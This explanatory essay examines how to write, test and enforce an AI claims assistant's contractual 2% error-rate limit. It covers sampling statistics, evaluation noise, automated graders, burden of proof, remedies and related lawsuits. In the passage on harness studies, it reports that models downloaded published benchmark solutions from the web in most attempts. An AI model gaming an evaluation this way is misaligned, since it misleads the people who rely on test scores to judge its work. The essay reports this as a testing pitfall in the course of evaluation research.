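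A sealed audit can't replace a test before launch, because real customers are already affected while the audit runs. Live traffic may also contain no serious attacks, so the buyer would still need red-teaming to find out how the assistant responds to them.

The same sample can be used to check whoever tested the assistant before launch. If that evaluator reported an error rate of r̂ and the true rate is p, its expected penalty per file under deVadoss's rule is

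p(1 − p) + (r̂ − p)²

This is lowest when the evaluator reports the true rate. The rule resembles Gujarat's bonus for accuracy. One sample of 500 files is too small to distinguish a careless evaluator from an unlucky one, so whoever pays the evaluator would have to combine the results of many audits.

### The price of small groups and fair marking

A sealed sample still contains very few cases from any small group. In deVadoss's example with a 5% threshold, an auditor needs 312 cases from a group to have an 80% chance of certifying it when it performs acceptably. If the group makes up a share m of all cases, an ordinary random sample has to contain about 312/m cases in total. At $40 per answer, the marking would cost:

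| Group's share of all cases | Cases to mark | Cost of marking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31,200 | $1,248,000 |
| 5% | 6,240 | $249,600 |
| 20% | 1,560 | $62,400 |
| Any share, sampling only from the group | 312 | $12,480 |

Sampling directly from the group is far cheaper, and the auditor can still seal the selection by choosing places in the queue of, say, flood claims. But it takes longer. If flood claims are 1% of 8,000 files a month, the auditor would need about four months to see 312. At a 2% threshold, it would take even longer.

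The parties should name the groups before the audit. Otherwise, the buyer could search the results until it found a region where the assistant had done badly by chance. Each named group also needs its own sample and a stricter standard of proof, because ten separate tests give an unreliable assistant ten chances to pass one by luck. Guarantees for ten regions would therefore require more than 3,120 marked files.

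None of these designs works if the people marking the answers have a stake in the result. deVadoss acknowledges having no statistical defence against a deployer that controls the marking. If the supplier's staff decide which answers are wrong, they can pass a bad assistant however carefully the auditor sealed the sample. The buyer's handlers have a reason to mark more answers wrong, since an eleventh error could let the buyer recover $600,000.

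Even independent markers can change the result by making mistakes. Suppose the assistant's true error rate is 1.5%, but the markers wrongly reject 1% of its correct answers. The measured rate would be about 2.5%, and the assistant would have roughly a 70% chance of failing. Two experts marking each answer separately, without knowing which side might benefit, would catch many of these mistakes. For 500 answers, this would cost about $40,000, or nearly 7% of the buyer's yearly fee, excluding the cost of paying someone to settle disagreements.

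## Whether a second test gives the same result

Suppose the tester finds nine errors in March, so the assistant passes under the 2% clause. In April the buyer pays another firm to repeat the test, and that firm finds thirteen, which is a failure. Chance alone often produces a gap of this size, even when both firms have worked properly and the supplier has changed nothing.

How much the two results are likely to differ depends on what the second firm repeats. If it marks the stored answers again, only the marking can change the result. If it runs the assistant again on the same 500 files, the model may answer differently, and the software or computers around it may have changed. If it draws 500 new files, it also tests the assistant on different claims.

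### Luck in the choice of files

An assistant with a true error rate of 1.5% makes 7.5 errors on average in 500 random files, but some samples happen to contain more of the claims it gets wrong. If p is the true error rate, the chance of more than ten errors is

P(fail) = 1 − Σ_{k=0}^{10} (500 choose k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(500−k)

An assistant at 1.5% fails the test 13.6% of the time, and each such failure is a *false breach* because the assistant meets the promised level. An assistant at 3% passes 11.5% of the time, and each such pass is a *missed breach*.

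If two firms each test the 1.5% assistant on their own random files, their counts will be within seven of each other about 95% of the time. Counts of five in March and twelve in April are therefore weak evidence that anything changed.

The formula assumes that an error on one file does not change the chance of an error on another. If a hundred of the files come from one storm and depend on the same policy wording, a single misreading could cause dozens of errors. Results then vary more than the formula predicts, so the tester should limit how many files come from one event.

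### Randomness in the model

A language model normally picks each piece of text partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. They tested three models with two harnesses (the software that gives a model tools, runs it on tasks and records the results) and two temperature settings, which control how random the model's choices are. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

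Across ten identical runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. One model's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% with the temperature set to zero, which in theory makes a model repeat itself exactly. This happens because the computers that run models introduce small differences in rounding and in how they group requests.

A small difference between two runs can change the result. In two attempts at one problem, a model produced the same first 93 tokens. It then searched a single file in one attempt and a whole folder in the other, and only the second attempt solved the problem. Longer jobs give a model more chances to diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, describes a model that scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

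Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester typically needs about nine runs of each system to detect a two-point improvement reliably, and 36 runs to detect a one-point improvement. These numbers don't transfer directly to the claims assistant, because the systems in the study solved between 16% and 64% of their tasks, and scores in that range can vary much more than an error rate near 2%. But the 1.5% assistant is only half a point below its limit, and smaller differences take more runs to detect.

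The parties also don't need to add the model's randomness to the 13.6% figure, because the formula already includes it when the assistant answers each new file once. Running the same 500 files again would reduce the effect of this randomness but would not show whether the original sample was unusually hard. For the same amount of marking, 1,000 files answered once give a better estimate than 500 files answered twice.

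### Harnesses, computing resources and hosts

If the second firm uses a different harness, the result may change for reasons unrelated to the model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 programming tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by zero to eight points between harnesses. The amount of text the model processed per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. But with only 50 tasks and one run of each combination, luck could explain most of the differences in pass rates.

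In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three harnesses. Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same model in the same harness. No harness was consistently best.

A few combinations of model and harness did show large effects. One model scored eight to nine points lower with one harness than with the others, apparently because that harness did not continue answers that had reached a length limit. Another model scored 14 points higher with that same harness than with one of the others. A buyer can't assume that a change of harness that barely affects one model's score will barely affect another's.

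Liu and Han also had to discard their early runs, because two families of models had downloaded the published solution from the web in 71% of their attempts. The 2% clause has a similar weakness, because closed claim files normally contain the handler's original decision. The tester must remove that decision before the assistant reads the files.

Mistakes in test software can have far larger effects than ordinary noise. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One benchmark cut off every answer at the first line break, which stopped one model before it answered anything. Correcting this and related settings raised that model's score by 85.9 points. If two tests of the claims assistant give 1.5% and 40%, the parties should look for a fault of this kind before they argue about the assistant.

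Computing resources matter most when a model has to run programs. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) reports an Anthropic study of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that tried six resource settings while keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. Scores were six points higher with the most generous setting than with the strictest.

As resources increased to about three times the recommended amount, crashes and similar faults fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but scores barely moved, because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, scores rose by nearly four points because models could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. The study's method was later used to recalibrate Terminal-Bench's tasks.

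The claims assistant needs little memory because it mostly reads and writes text, but it can still time out on a busy server. If timeouts spoil 0.5% of answers and count as errors, the assistant with a 1.5% error rate sees its chance of failing the test rise from 14% to about 41%. The clause should specify whether the tester may retry a timed-out file and how many times. Unlimited retries would favour the supplier, because the test would then ignore delays that handlers face in real work.

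Test results can also depend on which company hosts the model. Many companies offer the same open-weight model, but they may use different software or *quantize* it, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save money. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that offered OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Overall quality scores ranged from 73.8 to 78.6. On a maths competition, the gap was 9.5 points in the paper's detailed table but 12.5 in its abstract. The six services that used a less precise version averaged nine points lower on that competition than the other thirteen.

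Epoch AI, a research organisation, found even larger gaps for some models. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on a science benchmark with some hosts and below 40% with others, The Decoder reports. Much of this gap came from rejected requests and answers that hosts cut short, which Epoch AI deliberately counted as failures in this experiment. A buyer would experience those failures too, so they belong in a test of the service, but they are weak evidence about the model itself. The Chinese developer of the Kimi models also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts, and released a set of checks for them, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Schedule A should therefore name the host as well as the model.

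### Automated graders

Marking 500 answers by hand costs about $20,000, so the parties may want another language model to do it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models as graders. Each model was given the correct answers and marked 600 answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong. The graders averaged 96.5% accuracy across 60 combinations of model, instructions and reasoning effort.

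That accuracy is impressive but too low for the 2% clause. A grader that accurate would misgrade 17 or 18 of 500 answers, and the clause allows the assistant only ten errors. The true accuracy may also be lower, because the researchers treated the graders' own consensus as correct for most answers.

Replacing one grader model with another changed 4.1% of the marks on average, and 36.5% on ambiguous answers. The instructions affected the direction of the mistakes. With brief instructions, 81% of the graders' mistakes consisted of accepting a wrong answer, and with long ones only 52% did. The effect on a measured error rate is

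measured rate = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

Here m is the chance that the grader accepts a wrong answer, and f is the chance that it rejects a right one. If m is 40% and f is zero, an assistant with a true error rate of 3% appears to have a rate of 1.8% and passes about 71% of the time. Even a low f matters, as it does with human markers, because nearly all the answers are right.

Parties that know both rates can correct the result by solving the equation for p. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a more elaborate method to account for a grader's error rates in the estimate. Suppose a grader reports an error rate of 2.2%, with m at 20% and f at 1%. The true rate is then about 1.5%. But if f is really 0.5%, the true rate is about 2.1%, above the promised level. The parties would need thousands of expert-marked answers to distinguish reliably between these two values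 of f, so an automated grader is safer as a first filter. Experts could mark every answer it rejects and a random sample of those it accepts.

A grader can also give different verdicts on the same item. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports one that reversed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), graders choosing between pairs of answers needed an average of eleven votes to reliably recover a stable verdict. A consistent grader can still be inaccurate. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent grader across repeated runs of one benchmark, but it changed 19% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

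Automated graders are better at ranking systems than at measuring them against a fixed limit. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), three graders ranked eleven models almost identically, though they disagreed about a fair number of individual answers. *Omni-Persona* (2026) similarly found that a new grader changed absolute scores more than the main ranking. A grader is therefore more reliable for an agency comparing bids than for a buyer claiming a refund. Even rankings can be unreliable when the bids are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that scores from repeated runs of the same grader varied by about as much as the typical gap between models next to each other in the ranking.

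### Changes to the model or the benchmark

The benchmark may change between two tests. Snorkel AI compared 14 pairings of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and its revised version, 2.1. Most scored higher on the revision, one by 12.1 points. Some revisions correct serious faults. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, at 40% or more. If a supplier promises "at least 70% on Terminal-Bench" without a version number, changes by the benchmark's maintainers can affect whether the supplier meets that promise.

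Unannounced changes to the model are harder to detect, but a fixed set of secret files reveals them better than new files do. Suppose the assistant makes eight errors in March and fourteen in June. If the tester used different files each time, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. If it used the same files, it can check which answers changed. Suppose all eight old errors recur and six new ones appear. If the model had not changed, each of those six files would have been as likely to switch from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the chance of all six switching in the same direction would be 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%.

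This is good evidence that the assistant changed, but not that its true error rate exceeds 2%. The buyer could run a fixed set for early warning and use new files for the official test. It should replace the fixed set occasionally in case the supplier learns the answers.

Second tests often agree with the first. Epoch AI ran the science test GPQA Diamond itself and found that most of the scores developers had reported closely matched its own. This suggests that developers rarely invent or badly inflate these scores. This agreement is weaker support for a narrow contractual limit, because the benchmark has only 198 questions. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and chance could explain even that range.

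### Who bears the risk of bad luck

The 2% clause doesn't require either side to prove anything about the true error rate, but the parties could require the supplier to show with 95% confidence that it is below 2%. To pass, the assistant would have to make so few errors that a system with a true rate of exactly 2% would have at most a 5% chance of making that few. Such a system makes four or fewer errors in 2.8% of tests and five or fewer in 6.5%, so the assistant could make at most four.

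If the buyer has to show with the same confidence that the rate is *above* 2%, the assistant fails only with 16 errors or more. The chance of failing a 500-file test under each rule is:

| True error rate | Simple count: at most 10 errors | Supplier must prove: at most 4 | Buyer must prove: at most 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 56% | Under 0.1% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 87% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 42% | 97% | 5% |
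| 3% | 89% | Over 99.9% | 43% |
| 4% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 85% |

An assistant twice as good as promised fails more than half the time if the supplier has the burden of proof, and one twice as bad passes 15% of the time if the buyer has it. The supplier will include the risk of failing in its price. If a single failed test costs it $600,000, the supplier of the 1.5% assistant can expect to lose about $82,000 under the simple count, $522,000 if it has the burden of proof, and less than $3,000 if the buyer does.

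The simple count is a reasonable default for a claims assistant if handlers review its work. A stricter rule makes more sense when one error could injure someone, and a more lenient one when a chance failure would end a contract that both sides value.

A larger sample reduces the risk of a wrong result for both sides. With 2,000 files and a limit of 40 errors, the assistant with a 1.5% error rate fails about 3% of the time, and the one with a 3% error rate passes less than 1% of the time. If the supplier has the burden of proof, the limit becomes 29 errors, and the chance that an assistant with a 1% error rate fails drops from 56% to about 2%. Marking the files would cost about $80,000 instead of $20,000. Whoever has the burden of proof benefits most from the extra files, so the contract should fix the sample size before either side knows the result.

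A tolerance band is cheaper. The parties could agree that the assistant passes if it makes up to ten errors on the first 500 files and fails if it makes 16 or more. If it makes 11 to 15, the tester would draw another 500 files, and the assistant would fail if it made more than 20 errors across all 1,000.

| Rule | 1.5% assistant fails | 3% assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 14% | 11% |
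| Failure only after two separate failed tests | 2% | 22% |
| Tolerance band with combined count | 5% | 12% |

The second rule resembles the original clause if the supplier repairs nothing before the retest. It helps the supplier a lot, but it doubles the buyer's risk of keeping a bad assistant. The band removes most false breaches and hardly increases missed breaches, because the first test still counts. The 1.5% assistant would need the second sample about 13% of the time, so the average extra cost would be around $2,600.

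### Error budgets for repeated tests

Repeated tests need a different limit from a single test. If one failure in any month is a breach, the parties can agree on an acceptable chance of a false breach over the whole year and divide it among the tests. Raising the monthly limit from ten errors to fourteen reduces the 1.5% assistant's chance of failing at least once in the year from 83% to about 11%. The 3% assistant would still fail more than half its monthly tests, so the buyer would usually catch it within two months. However, even with the higher limit, an assistant at exactly 2%, which just meets the supplier's promise, would have a 64% chance of failing at least once in the year.

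Conversely, a bad system may eventually pass by luck if it can apply for certification repeatedly, for example after each update. deVadoss compares three ways of setting an *error budget*, which here limits the risk of wrongful certification across all attempts.

**Halving** gives each test half the error allowance of the one before. With a total of 5%, the first test may have a 2.5% chance of wrongly certifying a system whose true error rate is at the threshold, the second 1.25%, and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, however many tests follow, but the tests soon become almost impossible to pass. For a 2% threshold and 500 files per test, the system may make at most 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 errors in the first ten tests. From the eleventh test onwards, even a perfect score is not enough evidence to certify it.

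**Fixed reset**, the usual practice according to deVadoss, gives every test the full 5% again. Under the 2% clause, each test would allow four errors, so a good system's chance of passing would not fall from one test to the next. But an assistant with an error rate of exactly 2% would have a 29% chance of passing at least one of twelve tests, and almost a 50% chance of passing at least one of 24.

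**Alpha-investing** treats the allowance like money. The supplier starts with a balance and stakes part of it on each test. A pass earns more, and a failure loses the stake. If a test has error level α, a failure costs α / (1 − α), and that cost can't exceed the balance. Suppose the balance starts at 0.0475 and the supplier chooses a level of 2%, which allows three errors. If the assistant fails, the balance falls to about 0.027. If it passes and the reward is 0.05, the balance rises to 0.0975, and the supplier can afford a more lenient test next time. This method limits roughly the *share* of certifications that are wrong:

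E[wrongful certifications] / (E[all certifications] + η) ≤ 5%

E means the expected number, and η is a constant, here 0.95, that keeps the fraction stable when there are few certifications. The method does not limit the chance that at least one certification in a long series is wrong.

deVadoss simulated 5,000 series of 24 attempts, using audits of 400 cases and a 5% failure threshold. In each attempt the system had a 70% chance of being acceptable, with a 2% failure rate. Otherwise it failed at exactly the threshold rate. The results were:

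| Schedule | At least one wrongful certification | Acceptable systems certified |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1% | 21% |
| Fixed reset | 23% | 94% |
| Alpha-investing | 34% | 92% |

Alpha-investing did slightly worse than fixed reset on both measures. Its advantage is that its guarantee holds even when most of the systems are bad. This is because repeated failures use up the balance, while fixed reset gives a bad supplier unlimited chances. The simulation doesn't show this advantage well, since most of its systems were good and their passes kept refilling the balance.

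An insurer that certifies hundreds of systems may reasonably care about the share of wrongful certifications. The claims buyer has only one assistant and gains nothing if the insurer's other customers have good ones. The buyer would be better off with a fixed number of attempts, perhaps three a year, and a larger sample for each. The contract should also apply the limit to the supplier rather than to a product name. Otherwise the supplier could rename the assistant after three failures and get three more attempts.

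## Proving a breach and fixing the remedy

In the licensing example, the assistant makes 20 errors in a 500-file test after a model change on 1 June, and the buyer claims back the year's $600,000 in fees. Suppose the supplier refuses to pay, arguing that the tester marked correct answers as wrong, that the buyer's scans had deteriorated, and that the errors cost the buyer very little.

Bad luck would be a weak defense for the supplier, because an assistant with a true error rate of 1.5% makes 20 or more errors in only about one such test in 10,000.

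### Burden of proof and notice

A claimant in a civil case must normally show that its version of events is more likely true than not. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer that has accepted goods must prove any breach, and courts usually start by placing the same burden on a buyer of services. The 2% clause makes a breach fairly easy to prove. The buyer must show that the agreed tester ran the agreed test on the right configuration, that more than ten answers were wrong, and that the repair period ended without a pass. It doesn't have to prove that the true error rate is above 2%.

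The buyer would have a harder case if the official test never took place and its only evidence was its own sample, say 13 errors in 500 files. A system with an error rate of exactly 2% makes 13 or more errors about 21% of the time, so most statisticians would not call the result significant. But a court doesn't need 95% confidence. If every error rate had seemed equally plausible beforehand, 13 errors would make it about 87% likely that the true rate exceeds 2%. The supplier could reply that low rates were already more plausible because the assistant had passed in March.

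Under the Code, a buyer of goods also loses every remedy if it doesn't notify the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered the breach or should have discovered it. With an AI system, it is often unclear when the buyer should have discovered the breach. Handlers may correct a few more answers each week without anyone adding up the corrections, and the supplier could later argue that the buyer should have noticed sooner. The contract avoids this argument if it sets a fixed notice period, such as ten business days after the tester's report.

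A useful notice lists the version, the test date and the files the assistant got wrong. The June draft of the government's AI clause would have required similar detail for findings of bias, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

### Logs of a model that no longer exists

By the time lawyers are involved, the provider may have retired the model that failed in June, and the supplier never had a copy. A digest of the configuration would prove which version the tester used, but nobody can run a retired model from a digest, so the parties have to rely on what they saved.

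The record for each test file should include the scans, the assistant's version and settings, its full answer, the policy documents it retrieved, the time, and the tester's marks. Shumaker recommends that contracts require suppliers to preserve relevant logs and test results and to provide evaluation reports on request. The buyer should also keep its own copy, since the supplier may delete logs every month to protect customers' privacy or save money.

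American federal courts can act against a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence once it should expect a lawsuit. But unless the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, a judge cannot tell a jury to presume that it was unfavourable. Routine deletion in May, before anyone had complained, would probably bring no penalty.

A provider's own account of a fault can partly replace missing logs. *Anthropic faces a class action* (Drecksler, 2026) describes a suit over Anthropic's subscriptions. Anthropic had acknowledged backend problems in March and April that weakened the reasoning of its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it lose context and repeat tasks. The claimant, Isabelo Pascual, argues that subscribers paid the full price for a reduced service. The acknowledgement helps prove that something went wrong, but a subscriber without saved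 sessions would struggle to show how much worse the tool was for their own work.

The supplier of an AI system usually has better records than the customer, but it loses that advantage if its witness hasn't read them. In an arbitration over Tesla's Full Self-Driving package, Tesla's only witness admitted that he hadn't reviewed the customer's driving logs or checked what equipment the car had, according to Electrek's *Tesla was forced to reimburse Full Self-Driving in arbitration*.

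### Re-tests and competing experts

A re-test in September measures the assistant as it is in September. If the supplier has repaired it and it now makes eight errors, the re-test is good evidence that the repair worked, though after the deadline, but weak evidence that the June result was wrong. To challenge the June result, the supplier has to examine the stored answers.

Suppose its expert disputes 12 of the 20 errors. If all 12 objections succeeded, only eight errors would remain and the assistant would have passed.

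| Objection | Files | Contract term that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The scan was illegible | 5 | A definition of unreadable files, applied before the test |
| A court ruling in May changed what an exclusion means | 4 | A date that fixes the law and policy wording for the test |
| The server timed out | 3 | A limit on retries |

The buyer should have the experts re-mark all the answers, not just those the tester marked wrong. Re-marking only those can lower the error count but never raise it, and the tester may also have accepted some wrong answers. Re-marking the other 480 at $40 each would cost about $19,000, which is reasonable when $600,000 is at stake. As in other re-checks, the experts shouldn't see the first marks.

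If a metric is vague, two competent experts can measure different things. A current case against Anthropic over its Claude Max subscriptions illustrates this, though the dispute is about quantity, not accuracy. Anthropic sold two plans as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than its cheaper Pro plan. The customers understood this as usage per month, or at least per week. Anthropic argued that it meant usage in each five-hour session, and Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports its argument that it "never promised" fixed rates.

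In the *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026), the customers' lawyers, Vaca, Daffan and colleagues, compared emails that Anthropic sent to subscribers of each plan. Most Pro users could expect 40 to 80 hours a week with one model, while users of the largest plan could expect 240 to 480, which is six times as much rather than twenty. Both sides could accept these figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic had kept its promise.

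*Expert determination* can settle technical questions faster than a court can. The parties appoint one specialist and accept that person's decision as final, with narrow exceptions such as fraud or obvious error. For the 2% clause, the expert could decide whether the tester used the right configuration and which answers were wrong. A court or arbitrator would still decide legal questions, such as whether the refund is enforceable. Shumaker also advises the parties to agree in advance how they will share results, how one side can object and what evidence it may submit.

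The expert must follow the agreed method. In the English case *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), a contract for gasoil named a method for measuring density and made an inspector's finding binding. The inspector used a newer and more accurate method instead. The Court of Appeal held that the finding did not bind the parties, because the inspector had departed from the instructions. If an AI expert replaced the agreed 500-file test with a better one, the result could also fail to bind the parties.

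### Changed files and unrelated losses

The supplier also blames the buyer's scans. Suppose the buyer changed its scanning contractor in May. An expert could have the paper files scanned again at the earlier quality and run the assistant on them, several times if possible, because the model's answers vary. If the errors fall from 20 to about 14, the scans explain some of them, but the assistant would have failed even with the better scans. If the errors fall to eight, whether the supplier is in breach depends on the contract. A supplier that promised to handle the buyer's ordinary files has probably accepted the risk of poor scans, unless the buyer promised a minimum quality.

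This experiment needs a working copy of the model. If the provider has retired it, the expert can only check whether the wrong answers came mostly from illegible pages.

The buyer must prove its loss separately from the breach. The promise allowed for a 2% error rate, so only errors above that rate count toward the loss. If the buyer used the assistant for three months after the switch, the assistant processed about 25,000 files. At a 4% error rate, about 1,000 answers were wrong, 500 more than the promised rate allows. On the assumptions used earlier, handlers miss one wrong answer in fifty and each missed error costs $5,000, so the excess errors cost the buyer about $50,000.

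That estimate is imprecise because it comes from one test. With 20 errors in 500 files, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is about 2.5% to 6.1%, which puts the loss between about $12,500 and $102,500. Courts generally accept an estimate once the claimant has proved some loss, but the buyer would do better to audit its actual payments for those months.

A single large error is harder to attribute. Suppose the assistant misread one policy in July and the buyer wrongly paid $500,000 for a factory fire. Even an assistant that met the promise would have made some errors. If p is the true error rate and p₀ is the promised one, the share of errors that the breach explains is

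1 − p₀ / p

At a true rate of 4%, the probability that the breach caused the payment is exactly one half, so the buyer can't show from the rates alone that it probably did. To show that, the buyer would need a true rate more than twice the promised one. American courts have used similar reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court required statistical evidence that a drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

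Evidence about the particular error could strengthen the buyer's case. If stored answers from the spring show that the old model reliably found the exclusion that the new one missed, switching models probably caused the mistake. The supplier could still argue that it had promised an overall rate, not a correct answer on this file.

Some losses are unrelated to the failed test. If the assistant leaks customers' records, its 20 wrong answers about coverage aren't evidence of poor security, so the buyer needs a separate promise on data protection. A loss is also unrelated to the test if the assistant correctly found an exclusion but the handler ignored it and paid the claim.

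### Repair, damages and refunds

Most suppliers want a chance to repair the system before they pay anything. A repair can be hard to define for AI, because a new instruction that corrects one kind of answer may make another kind worse. The 2% clause therefore requires the repaired assistant to pass on fresh files. Shumaker also recommends a right to roll back an update that worsens the results, but a supplier can't roll back to a model that its provider has retired. A successful repair stops further losses, but it doesn't compensate the buyer for June and July unless the contract provides for that.

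If the repair fails, how much the buyer recovers depends heavily on the remedy. Suppose the buyer paid the $600,000 on 1 March and stopped using the assistant on 31 August, after three good months and three months with a 4% error rate.

| Remedy | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Service credits | 10% of the $50,000 monthly fee per point above 2%, for three months | $30,000 |
| Damages for lost value | $50,000 of excess errors | $50,000 |
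| Rescission | $600,000 less $250,000 for the use the buyer had | $350,000 |
| Termination and damages | $300,000 for six unused months, $50,000 for excess errors, $30,000 for a dearer replacement | $380,000 |
| Refund under the 2% clause | The year's fees | $600,000 |

**Service credits** are discounts on later bills. They are quick and the buyer doesn't have to prove a loss, but many contracts make them the buyer's only remedy. A supplier could then find it cheaper to credit the buyer $10,000 a month than to fix the assistant.

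**Damages for lost value** cover the difference in value between what the supplier promised and what it delivered. Here, that difference is mostly the cost of the extra errors, so the buyer can't claim the same $50,000 again as a consequential loss. Lost value can exceed the price. In *Chatlos Systems v National Cash Register* (1982), a company paid about $46,000 for a computer system that failed to perform most of the promised functions. The court valued a system that worked as promised at about $207,800 and the delivered one at $6,000, and awarded the difference.

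**Termination** ends the buyer's future obligations. A failed test may not be enough to let the buyer terminate, because the general law usually requires a serious breach. The buyer should also check that the contract provides for a refund of prepaid fees.

**Rescission** would require a false statement, such as an invented January score, not just a failed test. The buyer can't return six months of answers, so a court may deduct their value from the refund or, in England, award damages instead of rescission.

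The **refund** is the largest sum in the table, twelve times the estimated loss, and the supplier would probably challenge it as a penalty. English courts refuse to enforce a payment for breach that is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. The Uniform Commercial Code requires agreed damages to be reasonable in light of the expected or actual harm. The buyer can argue that it is only getting its money back, which the Code expressly allows as an agreed remedy in sales of goods. That argument is weaker for the months when the assistant worked well. A $450,000 refund, covering the fees from 1 June onwards, would be easier to defend and still large enough to deter a bad supplier.

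### Caps on liability

Many contracts limit the supplier's total liability to the fees for the past twelve months, in this case $600,000. If the buyer proved the termination losses of $380,000 and the $500,000 factory payment, it would recover $600,000 of the $880,000. A separate term often excludes "consequential" losses, and the supplier would argue that this exclusion covers wrong insurance payments. A buyer that wants to recover those payments should list them in the contract as a direct loss. The contract should also state whether a refund counts towards the cap.

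Courts usually, but not always, enforce such limits between businesses. In *Chatlos*, the court enforced the exclusion of consequential losses even though the supplier had failed to make the system work. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), England's Court of Appeal upheld a cap equal to the price because two experienced companies had negotiated the contract. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), the same court held a £100,000 cap unreasonable where the supplier carried £50 million of insurance. The supplier's software had overstated a council's population, which led the council to set its local tax too low.

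Fraud can remove a cap on liability. In *BSkyB v HP Enterprise Services* (2010), a supplier had told the broadcaster Sky that it could deliver a customer-service system within a certain time. The judge found that the supplier had done no proper analysis to support this and that a senior manager knew it. The £30 million cap therefore did not apply, and the supplier eventually paid £318 million to settle. A supplier that forecasts "at most 2%" and claims to have tested the assistant when it hasn't could face a similar risk.

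### What older cases treat as a promise

Courts have dealt with performance claims about computers for decades, and they consistently give more weight to specific statements. In *Consolidated Data Terminals v Applied Digital Data Systems* (1983), a manufacturer's specifications gave its terminals' transmission speed as 19,200 baud, but the terminals didn't reliably reach it. A federal appeals court treated the figure as an express warranty that a general disclaimer could not remove. A supplier that writes "98% accurate" in a technical specification is in much the same position.

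A statement without a number can also be a promise. In *Sierra Diesel v Burroughs* (1989), a salesperson's letter told a small repair business that a computer could put its inventory, receivables and invoicing "under complete control". The court held that this was a warranty, even though the standard forms excluded any terms outside them. The owner knew little about computers or contracts, so an insurance company with lawyers could not expect the same treatment.

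In *Anunziato v eMachines* (2005), a consumer case about laptops, the judge dismissed the marketing phrase "outstanding quality, reliability, and performance" as sales talk, but allowed a claim over a statement in the same marketing that the laptops had undergone the "most stringent quality control tests". An AI supplier can therefore create liability by boasting about its testing, even if it never publishes a score.

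The judge in the Claude Max case applied similar reasoning to a number with an unclear unit. Subscribers pay monthly, so they could plausibly understand "20x more usage" to mean usage per month, according to the *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (Justia). Anthropic's explanation was "two hyperlinks away" from the main sales pages, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026). In November 2026, the judge allowed the claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation to proceed and dismissed several others. The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, so the judge assumed the customers' factual allegations were true, and the customers still have to prove them.

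Subscribers also have to prove a loss. If value rose in proportion to usage, a $200-a-month plan that gave six times Pro's usage instead of twenty times would be worth $60 a month, $140 less than its price. Anthropic could answer that a subscriber who never reached the weekly limit lost nothing.

### The closest cases on AI performance

Rulings on a measured AI error rate in a commercial contract are hard to find, partly because many such disputes settle or go to private arbitration. An arbitration against Tesla comes fairly close. Marc Dobin, a lawyer, paid $10,000 for Full Self-Driving, but Tesla initially withheld it from drivers without a high enough "safety score". The arbitrator found that the feature was not "functional, operational, or otherwise available". Tesla had to pay $10,600, plus $7,975 in arbitration fees, according to The Deep Dive.

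Dobin later explained that the safety score was not part of the contract, and that the arbitrator refused to consider documents outside it. An "entire agreement" clause, which usually protects suppliers, can therefore stop them from relying on conditions they published elsewhere. The award concerned whether the feature was available, not how well it drove, and it does not bind other arbitrators.

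Another Tesla owner, Ben Gawiser, won $10,672.88 in a Texas small-claims court in 2026. Tesla had not responded to the claim, so the court never examined the software's performance. Tesla was still contesting the judgment when Electrek published *This Tesla owner won $10k in court for Tesla's FSD lies*.

In June 2026 two users of the AI search company Perplexity filed a proposed class action alleging that it sharply cut access to its Deep Research feature on the $20-a-month Pro plan and sent queries to less capable models without adequate disclosure (Daily Journal, *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits*, 2026). Konnath's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* (2026) reports that the users had fixed-term contracts and allege that the cuts came partway through their terms.

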